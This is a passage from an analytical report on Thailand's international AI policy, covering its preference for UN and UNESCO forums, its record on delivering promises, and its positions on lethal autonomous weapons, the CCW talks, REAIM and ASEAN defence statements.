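Thailand's first argument for working through the UN and UNESCO is that nearly every country belongs to both, whereas a summit host can leave Thailand out, as Britain did in 2023. A country that mostly uses AI made elsewhere also has an interest in common standards, because it has little power on its own to set terms for foreign developers.

The second argument is about development. In Bangkok, Paetongtarn said more had to be done to spread useful AI in developing countries and vulnerable communities. The UN is a natural place to make that demand because most of its members are developing countries.

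The third argument is that a universal forum lets Thailand work with the United States and China without joining a bloc led by either. Thai officials have not put this so plainly, but it fits what they do. Thailand has also kept up other ties. In 2024 it was a founding member of the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan, and, as UNESCO noted, it takes part in the AI working party of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

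This third argument worked well in 2024, when Washington and Beijing were sponsoring each other's resolutions, but it has since weakened. Since February 2026, supporting the UN panel has meant supporting a body the United States formally opposes. Washington also announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Thailand can still avoid choosing between the two powers, partly because many American allies also support the panel. The summits may now be the easier meeting place, since the United States and China both adopted the New Delhi Declaration, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026).

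Universal forums are also slow and tend to produce mild texts. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) welcomed the 2025 resolution as historic but raised questions about inclusion and impact. Thailand's response, in effect, is the sandbox and the AIGPC, since someone has to work out how to apply global texts when they are vague. This is a sensible role for a middle-sized country, provided that it does the work of applying them.

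### Promotion or delivery?

A sceptic could say that Thailand hosts forums and makes pledges mainly to promote itself, and some of the government's own publicity supports that view. The Thai National Security Council's *Thailand, Led by DPM Prasert, to Showcase Leadership*, a press release from before the Bangkok forum, promised delegates World Heritage sites and Thai culture, and presented their visit as a chance to show the country's "soft power" and bring money to local areas. Most host governments make similar statements, which are a problem only if little else follows.

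Thailand completed the readiness assessment and published it without removing the criticisms, which a government interested only in publicity would have had good reason to avoid. The policy also continued after a change of government. Prasert, then digital minister, said in Bangkok that a cabinet reshuffle would not interrupt the AI plan, and a year later his successor was still promoting the AIGPC in Geneva. ETDA has since produced a revised draft law and held a second AI Governance Week.

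Delivery is much weaker on the promises that would benefit other countries or protect individuals. The AIGPC was still taking shape a year after its launch, and people refused a loan by an algorithm still have no clear right to challenge the decision. The Star's *Thailand leads Asean in AI usage but faces challenges in readiness* (2026) reported high use of AI among Thai students and teachers but low readiness in understanding, ethics and support. The article appeared only eight months after the forum, too soon for a new curriculum to have had much effect, but UNESCO wanted AI ethics in schools by the end of 2026.

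Thailand has produced documents, held events and issued domestic guidance at a fair pace, so the charge of empty promotion goes too far. However, it has not yet shown that it can provide a regional service.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

Thai ministers talk mostly about harms that Thais already face. Paetongtarn's Bangkok speech covered deepfakes, disinformation and lost jobs. Prasert added automated scams, which Chaichanok's Geneva speech also covered. All three spoke about unequal access to AI. The readiness assessment has a similar focus, proposing a risk framework that would begin with health care, law enforcement, finance, education and public services.

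Thailand's statements on civilian AI hardly mention severe risks from the most advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Thailand did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did sign the Paris statement, which praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety but says little about such dangers. Thailand has come closest to addressing them through ASEAN, by accepting the Expanded Guide's short list of longer-term risks and joining the declaration of the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

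This order of priorities is understandable because call-centre gangs are robbing Thais now and no Thai company trains frontier models. But a dangerous model built elsewhere could still harm Thailand, which depends on foreign companies and governments to test the systems its people use. Thailand can ask for the results of those tests at the UN dialogue. According to the ministry's summary, Chaichanok instead used his speech in Geneva to offer a sandbox.

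## Thailand's call for rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

Thailand's strongest language on AI is about weapons. Its main concern is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Governments have discussed these for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Thailand is not one of the treaty's 128 parties, but it attends the Geneva talks on LAWS as an observer.

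### Which weapons count as autonomous

The working definition of LAWS used by the CCW's group of government experts covers weapons that can "select and engage a target" with no human intervention in those two tasks (Liu, 2025, *Southeast Asia Can’t Afford to Sit Out the “Killer Robots” Debate*). The definition does not mention AI, so an old system with simple software could qualify.

An automated gun that protects an airbase from mortar fire probably meets the definition, because nobody approves the individual shots. Its radar detects a shell, a computer works out the shell's path, and the gun fires, all within seconds. A soldier switches the system on and can switch it off. An armed drone does not meet the definition if a pilot chooses the target and gives the order to fire, however advanced the drone's navigation is.

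Liu says existing weapons that might qualify as autonomous include Israel's Iron Dome, the close-range guns on Vietnamese frigates, systems that protect tanks from missiles, and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area and then crash into their targets. Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in buying loitering munitions.

A future treaty might not ban every weapon that meets the definition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to *ระบบอาวุธสังหารอัตโนมัติ* (ปริญฐิติภา, 2026), an article by an analyst at Thailand's National Security Council, the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban systems that target people directly and keep others under effective human control. The airbase gun, which fires at shells, could remain legal under such rules.

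### What Thailand has asked for

In her October 2025 speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, Mahaguna called for "effective regulation", citing the dangers of indiscriminate effects and unpredictable consequences. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between fighters and civilians, which a commander cannot reliably do without being able to predict what a weapon will hit.

In April 2026, Mahaguna also told the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations to the Assembly, that military AI and autonomous weapons could make countries quicker to fight and set off new arms races. The Commission had failed to adopt its agenda, which she called a missed opportunity to start on recommendations about risk reduction, transparency and responsible behaviour. Countries could adopt such measures without a treaty.

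The speech also called for meaningful human control but did not define it. A soldier who sets the airbase gun to fire only at incoming shells, in a fixed area and for a limited time, arguably has such control without approving every shot. Control is arguably missing when an officer has only a few seconds to approve each of hundreds of targets chosen by a computer, even though the officer makes every final decision. The draft text in Geneva instead used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported in March 2026. That wording would give armed forces more room to argue that a low level of control suits a particular situation.

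ปริญฐิติภา concludes that Thailand has no clear position on LAWS and no national policy or draft law on them. The first conclusion is too harsh, because Thailand has said that it wants regulation, human control and respect for international law. But it has not said which weapons it would ban, how much human control is enough, or whether the rules must be binding.

### Votes at the General Assembly

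Thailand very probably voted for the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS. Of the UN's 193 members, 164 voted for the first in the First Committee in 2023. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 states supported the second in 2024 and 156 the third (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Few states were therefore outside the majority. Thailand had also joined a stronger call for negotiations in Geneva before the 2025 vote.

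Even a confirmed yes vote would not show that Thailand wants a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists far fewer states in favor of binding rules in November 2026 than voted yes.

Thailand was not among the 21 countries that first sponsored the UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The sponsors included the Philippines and Kiribati, which, like Thailand, is only an observer at the CCW talks. The draft calls on the CCW's parties to finish their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It also stresses the need to bring more countries into the CCW, which Thailand could help with by joining.

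The Assembly has adopted separate resolutions on AI in the military domain, a broader subject that includes uses such as intelligence analysis and planning. The first passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, so Thailand is very unlikely to have opposed it.

### An observer at the Geneva talks

The best evidence that Thailand wants negotiations is a joint statement from September 2025. Brazil read it out for 39 CCW parties, and Thailand, Kiribati and Samoa associated themselves with it as observers, according to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The statement described the group's draft as a "sufficient basis for negotiations" on an instrument, as quoted in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

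Only 42 states took this step, while 156 voted for the resolution weeks later, so joining means more than a vote would. Liu treats the statement as a call for a legally binding instrument. However, the quoted wording is only "an instrument", which could also mean a political declaration, so Thailand's support for negotiations is clearer than its support for a treaty.

Liu reports that Thailand otherwise "did not actively intervene" in the discussions at that session. The Philippines has been much more active. It supports a binding instrument and has helped the chair build consensus, but it did not join Brazil's statement. Liu suggests that it may have disliked the wording or lacked time to consult its capital. Singapore joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a different statement that did not call for negotiations.

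The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of a later meeting, the group agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of delay.

By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Thailand was probably one of the six supporters that were not CCW parties.

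The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November was to decide what to do next, and any party could block an agreement. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept observers out, so the other delegations continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

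The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc writes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, and supporters of a treaty accepted it because they feared leaving with nothing. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that countries failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

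This result is closer to what Thailand has asked for than it first appears, since Thailand has not publicly insisted on a treaty. But it postpones regulation that Mahaguna had called urgent a year earlier. Because Thailand is an observer and not a party, it had no vote on the outcome, and Russia's objection to observers would have applied to any Thai delegation.

### Thailand's absence from the REAIM list

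Thailand has been more reserved about voluntary commitments on military AI. The third REAIM summit, held in Spain in 2026, produced the *A Coruña Declaration* (REAIM, 2026). The list published with the declaration shows endorsements from 45 countries, including the Philippines and Singapore but not Thailand.

The document applies to all military AI, including software that only advises commanders. REAIM invites governments to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, assess risks before deployment, train operators and keep records that investigators can use after an accident. It recommends that each country appoint an official to coordinate this work. Under the document, advisory systems should support human judgement rather than replace it, but the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the circumstances. REAIM also invites countries to consider exchanging information and arranging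 ways to communicate in a crisis.

The air force would test the airbase gun against birds and civilian aircraft as well as mortar shells, train the crew to recognise the system's mistakes, and record each firing, all of which it could do without a treaty.

| | Thailand | Philippines | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party to the CCW | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joined the September 2025 call for negotiations | Yes | No | No |
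| First sponsor of the 2025 LAWS resolution | No | Yes | No |
| On the list of REAIM 2026 endorsers | No | Yes | Yes |

Thailand's absence from the REAIM list is surprising because the country usually favours voluntary rules for civilian AI. The absence does not necessarily mean opposition, and the Thai government has not publicly explained it. Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica, which all joined the September 2025 call for negotiations on LAWS, are also missing from the list. Other countries that joined the call, including Austria, France and Germany, endorsed REAIM as well, so supporting negotiations did not prevent a government from endorsing REAIM.

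### ASEAN's defence ministers

Thailand has accepted similar principles through ASEAN. In February 2025 the bloc's defence ministers adopted a joint statement in Penang, Malaysia, on AI in the defence sector. They committed members to promoting responsible use and stated that accountability can "never be transferred to machines" (ASEAN, 2025). They also recognised the need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force.

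The ASEAN defence ministers also called AI a major catalyst for innovation in defence, noted that members' armed forces were already adopting it, and promised to cooperate on training, research and technology transfer. Their Penang statement does not mention LAWS or call for a treaty. Thailand's diplomats have gone further in New York and Geneva than its defence minister did with his ASEAN colleagues, although every member had to accept the Penang statement.

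The statement leaves most of the practical work for later. *AI in Defence* (Abdul Rahman, 2025) suggests using joint military exercises to work out a minimum level of human oversight that the whole region could accept. It also proposes that countries give notice before deploying drones near maritime borders.

### Drones in the conflict with Cambodia

A similar arrangement for land borders might have helped Thailand and Cambodia in 2025, when they fought a conflict in which armed drones caused damage. Liu notes that Thailand joined the call for negotiations soon afterwards, and sees this as a sign of how much concern increasingly autonomous weapons are causing. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Mahaguna did not mention the conflict in either speech, and armed drones are not LAWS if people choose the targets.

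That distinction may be difficult to maintain in a future conflict. An enemy can jam the radio link a pilot needs to control a drone, and one response is to install software that lets the drone continue the attack alone. A person has still selected the target if the software only follows a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. If the software loses that vehicle and picks another, the drone meets the working definition of LAWS, although the two versions could look identical from the ground.

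Thailand has security reasons both to use military AI and to support international rules on it. ปริญฐิติภา writes that Thai forces already use drones and automated surveillance in the far south, where they are fighting an insurgency, and that semi-autonomous systems could help guard borders and shipping. But Thailand imports most of its military technology, sometimes with algorithms that it cannot inspect. International rules would help Thailand as a buyer because they would give foreign manufacturers more reason to build in human control from the start.

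### The landmine ban as a model

In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a paper published on the Foreign Ministry's website in February 2026, Kamnerdrat (2026) argues that Thailand should do much more. Kamnerdrat writes as a graduate student at Peking University, so the paper is not official policy. Kamnerdrat describes Thailand's role in the talks on autonomous weapons as limited. Officials often see the issue as remote from Thailand's main foreign policy interests, and diplomats lack the technical expertise to deal with it.

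ปริญฐิติภา also finds a shortage of specialists and poor links between security agencies. She calls Thailand a party to the CCW, whereas Brazil's statement and Liu both list it as an observer.

Kamnerdrat's model is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 1996, a CCW review conference made only small changes to the rules on mines because any single government could block stronger ones. Canada then started a separate process for countries that wanted a ban. Campaign groups collected evidence about civilian casualties, helped draft the treaty and pressured reluctant governments at home. More than 150 countries have since joined. The comparison became more relevant when the CCW's 2026 conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, nine months after the paper appeared.

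But Kamnerdrat acknowledges that autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines. Landmines had visible victims, while critics can dismiss warnings about LAWS as futuristic. This difference is shrinking, as Stanciuc reports that campaigners say armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The campaign against LAWS is also more divided, and Kamnerdrat argues that it has not persuaded any major military power to leave the CCW's consensus process. France now wants a partly binding document but is still working within the CCW. A ban on LAWS would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could make a drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

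Kamnerdrat recommends that Thailand form a working group of robotics experts, lawyers and humanitarian organisations to help the Foreign Ministry write specific proposals on human control. The precedent is the Thailand Mine Action Center, which has worked with outside groups such as Norwegian People's Aid on surveys and clearance. Kamnerdrat also wants Thailand to host a regional forum on AI in defence that is open to civil society.

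The working group is the better of these ideas, because Thailand already hosts plenty of meetings on AI, while its statements on weapons give little detail. The group could start from Nonviolence International Southeast Asia's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a primer written for Thai policymakers.

Thailand's disarmament record gives some reason to think it could play a larger part. Thailand supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it is willing to accept a treaty that the strongest military powers reject. Thailand and Ireland have acted as informal facilitators on how that treaty fits with other disarmament agreements. Thailand has also backed the political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas.

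Thailand gave up little by joining the nuclear treaty because it had no nuclear weapons. The mine ban is a better test of its support for weapons bans, since it required Thailand to give up a weapon its own army held and to clear large areas of land. Thailand still defends the ban. In October 2025 its UN ambassador condemned the use of anti-personnel mines, according to *Thailand condemned the use of anti-personnel mines* (Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations, 2025). Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. Both countries belong to the treaty, which has not prevented this dispute but gives Thailand a rule to cite. A treaty on LAWS could be similarly useful to a country that cannot match the largest armies.

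Thailand has a weaker record on joining other arms treaties. At an August 2026 meeting on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, Thailand (2026) still described itself as a signatory state, more than a decade after the treaty opened for signature. It has not joined the CCW at all. Joining would give Thailand a vote in the talks on LAWS, which now run until 2028, though Liu notes that the process is lengthy and usually requires legislation.
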